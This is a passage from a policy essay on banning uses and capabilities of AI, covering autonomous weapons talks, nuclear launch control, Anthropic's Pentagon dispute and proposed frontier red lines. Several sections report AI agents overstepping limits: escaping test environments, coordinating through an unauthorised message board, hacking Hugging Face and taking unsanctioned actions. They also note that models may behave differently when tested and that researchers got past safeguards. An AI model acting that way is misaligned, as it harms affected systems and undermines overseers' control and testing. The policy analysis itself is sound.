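Congress could override all of these state laws through federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to one to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous.

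The order can't repeal a state law by itself. It asked officials to draft a federal law that would, but Congress has not passed one. New York and California approved their toy bans after the order, so it hasn't stopped states from legislating. Members of Congress have introduced a bill on AI toys, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

Trump's order said the draft federal law should exempt state laws on child safety and on governments' own use of AI. The toy bans would probably qualify for the first exemption and New York City's school policy for the second. Illinois's therapy law protects mainly adults, so it fits neither, though the state could argue that it is regulating a profession, as states have long done. But the exemptions apply only to the proposed law, and the order doesn't stop the task force from challenging a toy ban in court.

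## Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and mass surveillance

Most existing bans on uses of AI restrict companies, schools or local police, but a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict the national governments that have to agree to it, and some of them want the weapons. The EU avoided this problem by leaving military and national-security uses out of the AI Act. Limits on these uses therefore have to come from treaties, promises between governments, each country's own laws, or the companies that supply the software.

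### Prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The user doesn't pick the particular target. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. Such a weapon doesn't need AI. A landmine is a crude example, and some warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. A drone that steers itself towards a target a soldier has chosen is not autonomous in this sense.

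The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose behaviour and effects the user can't understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people, such as drones that hunt for soldiers. Other autonomous weapons, such as a warship's anti-missile gun, would be allowed, with limits on what they attack, how long and how widely they operate, and whether they can be used near civilians. A person would normally have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

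The restriction on targets would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object, the bus is a lawful target only while the soldiers are on board, so a weapon activated then might hit it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

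### What meaningful human control requires

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often describe its purpose as keeping "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Switching a weapon on can't count as meaningful control, because then a landmine would meet the standard. But if a person had to approve every shot, a ship's gun would often be too slow to stop a missile.

Governments have tried to specify something in between. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its proposed measures included limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft also said that a weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, and that people should be able to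 deactivate it in time or it should disable itself.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack tanks in two square kilometres of empty desert for the next 20 minutes. She has a good idea of everything it might hit. She would not have a good idea if she sent the same drone, with the same software and order, over a town for three days. Much of her control therefore comes from limiting where and for how long the drone operates, which she can do without approving each strike.

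Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions can't replace control while an autonomous weapon is in use, and that these weapons may need to operate at human speed. Slowing them down would remove one of the main reasons for buying them. But an officer who has five seconds to approve each target is much like a judge who signs whatever sentence the software proposes.

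### Dignity, the law of war and escalation

The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is the same as the one against machine sentencing, that nobody has weighed what the decision means for the person it affects. The argument is stronger for weapons because the decision is to kill, and the victim can't consent or appeal. But a soldier who fires artillery at a distant trench hasn't considered the people in it as individuals either, which weakens the argument.

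The argument from the law of war rests on attackers' legal duties rather than on dignity. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must call off an attack if the facts change. The ICRC argues that people must make these judgements, so the user of an autonomous weapon has to assess in advance every strike it might make. This is hardest when the targets are people. A soldier gains legal protection the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that recognises uniforms perfectly would still kill such soldiers unlawfully if it couldn't recognise surrender or injury.

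Autonomous weapons could cause escalation even if each one operates within the law. If two navies send autonomous boats to patrol the same strait, one boat may misclassify a turn as an attack and fire, and the others may fire back before any officer knows what has happened. Each navy might prefer slower weapons on both sides, but neither will want to have the only slow ones. A treaty could help if each side could trust the other to comply.

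The main reply to these arguments is that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't have to protect itself.

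This may turn out to be true for some targets, but a lower error rate per strike doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. In a hypothetical example, soldiers who make 100 strikes with a 3% error rate hit the wrong target three times, while an army that uses cheap autonomous drones for 1,000 strikes with a 1% error rate does so ten times. A software fault can also affect every drone at once, and an enemy will look for ways to cause one. The claim about accuracy is a good reason to allow autonomous weapons against tanks and missiles, where designers can test it. It is a much weaker reason to allow them against people, because a test would have to cover all the ways people surrender or get hurt.

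The ICRC also warns that police could use weapons built to target people, and that armed groups could acquire them. Greater accuracy would increase that danger, as it does with face recognition.

### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can stop an agreement that all the others want.

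On 4 September 2026 the group of experts agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. This was the first time the group had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. But consensus required major concessions. In late August the ICRC had called two parts of the draft essential: a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. After the agreement, Brazil complained that the final version had diluted the prohibitions and dropped the references to all three qualities. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the UN transcript. The draft had already lost the provision restricting the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and it didn't ban targeting people.

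The parties then met in Geneva for their review conference and, on 21 November, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, mainly because the United States and Russia opposed it, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

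Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that tracks governments' positions, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

The opponents give different reasons. Russia says existing law already applies and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thinks each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants more work on how existing law applies. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security conditions. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Singapore shares the aim of binding rules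 but thinks a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons.

Supporters could proceed without consensus. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. South Africa, which wants negotiations, cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere because that could deepen the divisions. Singapore's objection is also serious, but the landmine treaty's record suggests that a treaty can reduce harm even when the largest military powers stay out.

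### What made earlier weapons bans hold

| Ban | Had armies already used the weapon? | Who checks compliance? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | No | No inspectors | Armies have not adopted them |
| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | Yes, widely | Mainly the states themselves, through reports | Far fewer victims, but five recent European withdrawals |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Yes | International inspectors | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
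| Biological weapons (1972) | Yes, on a limited scale | No inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining |

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or damage equipment. The ICRC considers it one of the most successful weapons bans because governments agreed on it before armies had used the weapon, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on.

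Early timing is probably only part of the explanation. Governments also find it easiest to ban a weapon early if they don't much want it, and an army that can shoot an enemy soldier gains little from being able to blind him. Armies have more reason to want autonomous weapons, because a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. The comparison is more encouraging for autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC says that armies typically still use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so a ban on weapons that target people would take less away from armies now than in ten years.

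Armies had used anti-personnel landmines for decades before the 1997 treaty banned them. Governments first tried to control the mines with fences, warning signs and limits on how long they stayed active, but most decided these measures were not enough. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. The number of victims still fell greatly, partly because most other countries stopped making and laying mines.

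The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has held less well in countries that fear an invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. This was lawful, because the treaty lets a country withdraw with six months' notice unless it is at war. Ukraine, which is at war, said it was suspending the treaty instead. These governments had accepted the ban when they expected to lose little by it. After 2022, mines became more valuable to them, and the treaty did not bind Russia. Governments could leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reasons.

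The conventions on chemical and biological weapons each prohibit a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. States declare their chemical stockpiles and relevant factories, and an international organisation inspects them. In 2023 its inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the biological convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. One American objection was that inspections could expose the secrets of honest companies and still miss a weapons programme, since the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons.

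Inspections didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons, and most countries haven't built biological weapons even without inspections. But chemical weapons inspections helped convince governments that their rivals were destroying their stocks. That assurance matters more the more useful a weapon is, so it would matter a great deal for autonomous weapons.

### Why software is harder to inspect

An inspector at a chemical plant can take samples and count the tanks, and the owner would need months to rebuild a dismantled plant. An inspector at a drone base might confirm that each drone waits for a soldier's approval before it attacks, but the air force could remove that step the next morning with a software update. The update might take a few minutes, and the drones would look exactly the same.

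Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check later whether it had changed. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors examine their weapons' code, and somebody would have to check thousands of drones, many of them at the front. Even an unchanged fingerprint wouldn't show what software trained on examples will do in a situation its testers never tried.

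Some weapons software keeps learning after activation, so it can change without an update. The ICRC argues that a state must repeat its legal review whenever such changes affect how the weapon selects or attacks targets. The GGE on LAWS included reviews of significant modifications in its 2025 draft, but France and the United States both later listed the subject as unfinished, according to the UN transcript. France also listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

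If governments can't agree on how to review their own modified weapons, they are unlikely to let rivals inspect them. A treaty could instead require governments to record who activated a weapon, where and for how long, and to hand over these records after a suspicious attack. A government could still falsify its records, but investigators could compare them with evidence from the wreckage and the victims.

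### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have agreed more easily that a machine should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia joined neither statement.

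The case for this ban hardly depends on how accurate the software is, because even a very small error rate would be too high when a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. The usual example is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected by clouds had triggered the alarm.

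Leaders also give up very little under the ban, because they want to make this decision themselves. A possible exception is a government that fears a surprise attack might kill its leaders, and so might want a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step.

These commitments are narrow, and none provides for inspections. The US-China statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but doesn't mention the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide, and a screen reporting with 99% confidence that missiles are on the way, would formally be in control but have little basis for disagreeing with it. Extending the ban to warning software would be harder, because governments have used computers to detect attacks since the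 Cold War and better software could prevent false alarms. A more realistic rule would require at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tried to impose limits that governments had not agreed on. The company had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. It was willing to let the military use Claude for many purposes, including intelligence analysis and planning, but wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and refused to give those assurances.

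Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each limit in a statement that February. He argued in effect for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, writing that current AI was not reliable enough for them but that they might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Officials could never read that much material, but AI could combine it into a profile of almost anyone. Opponents of facial recognition make a similar argument, that people lose their privacy when it becomes easy to find things out about them.

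The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide what the armed forces could do. It argued that elected officials and the law set those limits, and that a commander shouldn't have to ask a company whether an operation complies with its terms. This is a reasonable argument about who should make the rules, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei's point about surveillance, because buying data can be legal, and "all lawful purposes" would include it.

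In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The September ruling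 still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning makes it hard for any supplier to enforce such a ban. The government can treat a company's ability to monitor or change its model after delivery as a threat, but without that ability the company has no way of knowing whether the military is respecting the contract, especially on a classified network. Anthropic argued in its lawsuit that it could not alter or switch off Claude during military operations. That was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it also meant the company would have had to trust the Pentagon to observe both limits.

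A customer can also switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract and its technical safeguards still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Suppliers can also abandon their own limits, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

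A supplier's ban can still be useful for a while, because a developer often knows better than its customers where its model fails and can set a limit years before a legislature or a UN conference does. But the ban binds at most that company's customers, and in this case the most powerful one punished the company for trying to impose it. Congress could settle the argument about authority by writing both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

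## Proposed bans on dangerous capabilities of frontier AI

Anthropic tried to limit what one customer did with its model, but other proposals would forbid any developer to release, or in some cases to build, AI with certain dangerous abilities. In September 2025 two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the most prominent of these proposals, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 public figures signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

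### The Global Call and the United Nations

The call defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It gives examples without endorsing any of them. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern the systems themselves: AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that nobody can shut down immediately.

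The campaigners want a treaty that lists prohibitions, gives auditors a way to check compliance and sets up an independent oversight body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a first step, they hoped for a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by a group of willing governments. Neither had appeared by early December 2026.

Speakers from 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario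 Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that companies could not manage these risks through self-regulation.

The United States opposed any international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept in a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with a first dialogue planned for November. Such a channel could help in a crisis, but it doesn't ban any capabilities.

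On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after a decade in office. His successor will therefore have to pursue the framework, which need not contain any bans.

Two days later a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft concerns the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and its support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Many opponents objected mainly to the procedure. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Governments that disagree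 about where to hold the discussion are very unlikely to agree on prohibitions by the end of the month.

### Three tests for a red line

Governments willing to ban dangerous AI abilities would still have to decide which ones. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues wrote in 2025, proposes three tests. The forbidden behaviour should be clear, meaning well defined and measurable. It should be obviously unacceptable, because it does severe harm and breaks widely shared norms. The ban should be universal, applying in the same way in all contexts, places and times.

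Russell and his colleagues listed nine possible red lines and admitted that some of them fail. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. A paragraph that means nothing to a beginner might give an expert the one missing step. Bans on defamation and discrimination are not universal, because countries define both differently.

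They also wanted compliance with red lines to take much more than a simple output filter, so that developers would have to build safer systems. That makes sense as a way to improve engineering, but it's a strange condition for a ban. A legislature would have good reason to forbid a terrible harm even if a simple filter could prevent it.

Failing the test of clarity needn't rule out a ban either, because legislators can replace a vague description with a list or a threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe the rules on dual-use research in the life sciences as the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous capabilities by thresholds. A 2012 American policy of this kind named particular pathogens and types of experiment, so officials didn't have to guess each scientist's intentions.

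The three tests don't cover the benefits lost under a ban or whether anyone could enforce it. The table therefore adds tests for severity, residual risk, benefits forgone and detectability, and applies all seven to four candidates.

| Test | Help with biological weapons | Autonomous hacking | Self-replication | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Weak: depends on the user's knowledge and intent | Good for entering a system without permission | Good for unauthorised copying; poor for the mere ability to copy | Weak: covers much ordinary programming |
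| Obvious unacceptability | Strong | Strong without the owner's permission; absent with it | Strong if nobody authorised it | Weak: many people want faster research |
| Universality | Strong: most states have renounced these weapons | Weak: governments hack one another | Fairly strong: few would want AI they can't contain | Weak: leading developers and some governments want it |
| Severity | Possibly millions of deaths | From minor theft to failure of hospitals or power grids | Depends on what the copies do; may be irreversible | Disputed, possibly the greatest of the four |
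| Residual risk | High if users can get past the filters | High: models have already escaped from tests | Uncertain: depends on security around the model | Unknown |
| Benefits forgone | Small for a narrow ban, large if it covers ordinary biology | Large if defenders lose the skill | Small | Very large |
| Detectability | Tests before release; misuse is hard to see | Victims may notice a break-in, but not who did it | Provider can watch its own servers, not copies elsewhere | Mostly invisible outside the company |

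### Biological weapons and hacking

The case for banning AI help with biological weapons depends mainly on how severe an attack would be, and nobody can estimate the probability of one well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If 100 people in the world would try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 1. If only one person would try, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Tests of the model can't show how many people would try.

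A ban on every model that can help with advanced biology would also take a useful tool from vaccine developers. A narrower rule could forbid the public release of models that give beginners substantial help with biological weapons, but let approved laboratories use those models. For the laboratories, the rule would work as a licensing system. The public would give up little, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory needs these capabilities.

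Hacking is different because the useful skill and the dangerous one are nearly the same. Someone has to find a weakness in software before anyone can repair it, and defenders often have to show that an attack would work before the software's owner takes the weakness seriously. A Microsoft executive told the Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes. Defenders banned from using capable AI would struggle to repair weaknesses that quickly, and criminals would ignore the ban. The call's example allows for this, since it would forbid only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous hacking agents.

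Banning AI systems from breaking into computers is easier to justify than banning the ability to do so. The ban would apply whenever the computer's owner had not given permission. Most countries already punish people who break into computers, but those laws generally require that a person intended the break-in, and it isn't obvious that anyone did in the best-known cases of 2026.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which cites a report by the UN's scientific panel. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action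 against real systems or people in ten test runs. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real.

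These cases happened during tests, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented them. A rule that held developers responsible for any unauthorised break-in by their AI, whether or not anyone intended it, would cover them. Strict requirements to isolate tests from the internet would also cover them, but those are mitigation rather than a ban.

### Self-replication and AI research

Proposals to ban self-replication differ in whether they prohibit the behaviour or the capability. The World Economic Forum's version would forbid AI systems to copy themselves autonomously, while the Global Call would forbid people to develop or deploy systems "capable of" replicating without explicit human authorisation.

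A ban on AI systems that are able to copy themselves would probably forbid too much. An AI agent that can rent a server, move files and install software has most of the skills it needs to run a copy of itself. Its success would then depend largely on getting hold of its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. A developer could prevent that with good security, without making the agent less capable. Companies also have ordinary reasons to let an agent start more copies of the same model, such as splitting up a large job.

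A ban on unauthorised copying would not affect those uses. Of the four candidates, it comes closest to passing all the tests, since it is fairly clear and would place almost no burden on honest users. It would still need to define authorisation, so that a company that told its agent to "do whatever is necessary" could not later argue that it had authorised the copies.

Russell and his colleagues didn't list a ban on AI that improves AI. The Global Call's example would cover systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without authorisation, but it doesn't define "significantly". By late 2026 a ban on any use of AI to improve AI would have stopped ordinary work at the leading companies. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two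 to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Any workable line would therefore have to be a threshold. A legislature could base it on how much AI speeds up progress, how much of the research goes ahead without human review, or whether testing can keep up. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three months. Evaluators can finish testing each model if a better one arrives every six months, but if one arrives every two months, the company will always be building on models that nobody has fully tested. A pause that began at that point and ended when the evaluators had caught up would have a clear reason.

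Outsiders would find such a threshold hard to check. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. An independent body can therefore estimate the pace of progress only if the company gives it access to internal data, and the public can't fully check the result.

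### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

A treaty is easier to negotiate when countries already have similar laws. The mapping study looked for such laws in the rules and policies that 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan, had in place at the end of July 2026. It excluded military and national-security rules, as well as the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models. One of its authors works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, but the findings are not favourable to the campaign.

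Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target a capability and 13 target an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, or roughly five. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Most of the existing law covers subjects such as manipulation, children's safety and surveillance, for which countries could adapt older laws.

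Rules on losing control of AI differ widely between countries, and no two of the following examples apply in the same circumstances. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. An assessment framework in New South Wales, Australia, calls for limits on self-replication and for switches that stop a system at once. India's guidelines recommend that a human approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers should not proceed.

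Enforcement is even less developed. In the study, 56% of the prohibitions specify no means of detecting a breach. Of the other 56 or so, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight name an outside monitor. Absolute bans mention detection less often than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 omitting it. Legislators often put absolute bans in criminal codes or ethics charters, where enforcement depends on somebody complaining, whereas conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

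No prohibition in the study defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. A developer trying to obey a ban on dangerous capabilities in these countries would therefore have no threshold to test a model against.

### Why tests can miss a capability

An inspector can look for a capability before anyone has misused it. To learn whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, researchers can run a human uplift test, which measures how much the model adds to people's existing abilities. They give beginners a harmless task that requires similar skills, and let half use the model and half only a search engine. If 4 of 50 succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the increase is large. A law could set its threshold at a particular increase in the success rate.

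The mapping study found 136 provisions on testing and checking AI, but only two mention human uplift tests, one in the EU's code of practice and one in the British institute's description of its methods. Twenty-one mention safety tests, and most of those don't specify what result would count as failure. Ninety of the 136 allow developers or users to assess themselves.

A test also shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Someone else may get it to do more by prompting it better or giving it more tools and time. METR and Apollo Research, which test models before release by agreement with the developers, work under these limits. According to the mapping study, evaluators describe their access as inconsistent and get days rather than weeks for the work. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility the European Commission's guidance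 on manipulation already covers.

Tests are particularly likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to copy itself without permission in one task out of 10,000. The chance that it never does so in 1,000 independent tests is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will try about 100 times a day.

Failing to find a dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. A regulator can safely act on a finding that a model can do something dangerous, but if testers find nothing, the model may still have an ability that nobody has brought out yet. Lawmakers could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level that would be dangerous and requiring new tests whenever somebody finds a better way to use the model.

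### Open weights and internal use

Most proposals for capability bans would take effect at release. How well that works depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, suspend suspicious users and correct a filter that fails. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove those safeguards. A regulator should therefore test an open-weight model with its refusals trained out, as a determined user would run it. For a model on the provider's servers, the regulator could take the provider's safeguards into account. Under this approach, the law could allow a company to sell access to a model but prohibit it from publishing the weights.

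A strict rule for open weights would prevent researchers from studying the model closely and leave smaller companies dependent on the few firms that sell access. The rule would also have to bind foreign developers to have a lasting effect. If one country forbids the release of a model and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable one nine months later, the ban has delayed access by nine months. That may be enough time to repair vital software or stockpile vaccines, but the delay helps only if somebody does this work.

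Internal use is a larger gap. A company can run a model for months before releasing it to customers, and some of the most serious risks arise during that time. The model could speed up research inside the company, escape from a test, or be stolen. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research until a system reaches the market, so a European ban on release would not cover these risks.

To close the gap, a law would have to apply from the moment a model passes a threshold in training or testing, whether or not the company plans to sell it. The company would then have to report the result and secure the model, and perhaps stop using it for certain work. Such a rule would be much more intrusive than a sales ban, because inspectors would need to see a company's most valuable secrets. It would also rely on employees to report what inspectors can't see.

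### Company thresholds, licences and export controls

The closest thing to capability bans today is the developers' own commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework based on this idea. In its framework, as quoted in the Global Call, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

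These thresholds are conditional, like the EU's ban on sexual images, which depends on safeguards, but the company decides whether it has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That was more candid than waiting for proof, but it also shows that the arrangement is weak, because no outside authority set the threshold or decides what has to happen next.

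Licensing would give those decisions to a public authority. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious weaknesses and allows the AI Office to impose fines, but developers don't need permission to release a model. According to the mapping study, they don't have to use an outside tester either.

The United States had neither a ban nor a licensing system for frontier AI when its government became alarmed about two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the episode. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any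 foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days later.

The order was formally a licensing rule but worked as a worldwide ban. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it remains unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed Amazon's finding. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the government relied on export law, yet the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that no statute allowed the order.

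| | Company thresholds | Licensing | June 2026 export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | A public authority | The Commerce Department |
| When it takes effect | When the company judges that a model has reached the threshold | Before release | After release, within hours |
| Evidence | Mostly the company's own tests | Tests the authority requires | A reported way past the safeguards |
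| Main weakness | The company can change its threshold | The authority may lack skilled staff, or favour established firms | No published evidence and a doubtful legal basis |

The order came a few months after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, so some observers saw it as retaliation. Without relying on that theory, Rasser argues that even if the government was right about the danger, it needed a trusted procedure for checking the claim and a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. The agency could, for example, have suspended only the function that the Amazon researchers had exploited while it checked their work. If it had confirmed a serious danger, it could still have ordered the company to switch off the models.

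### The case against capability bans

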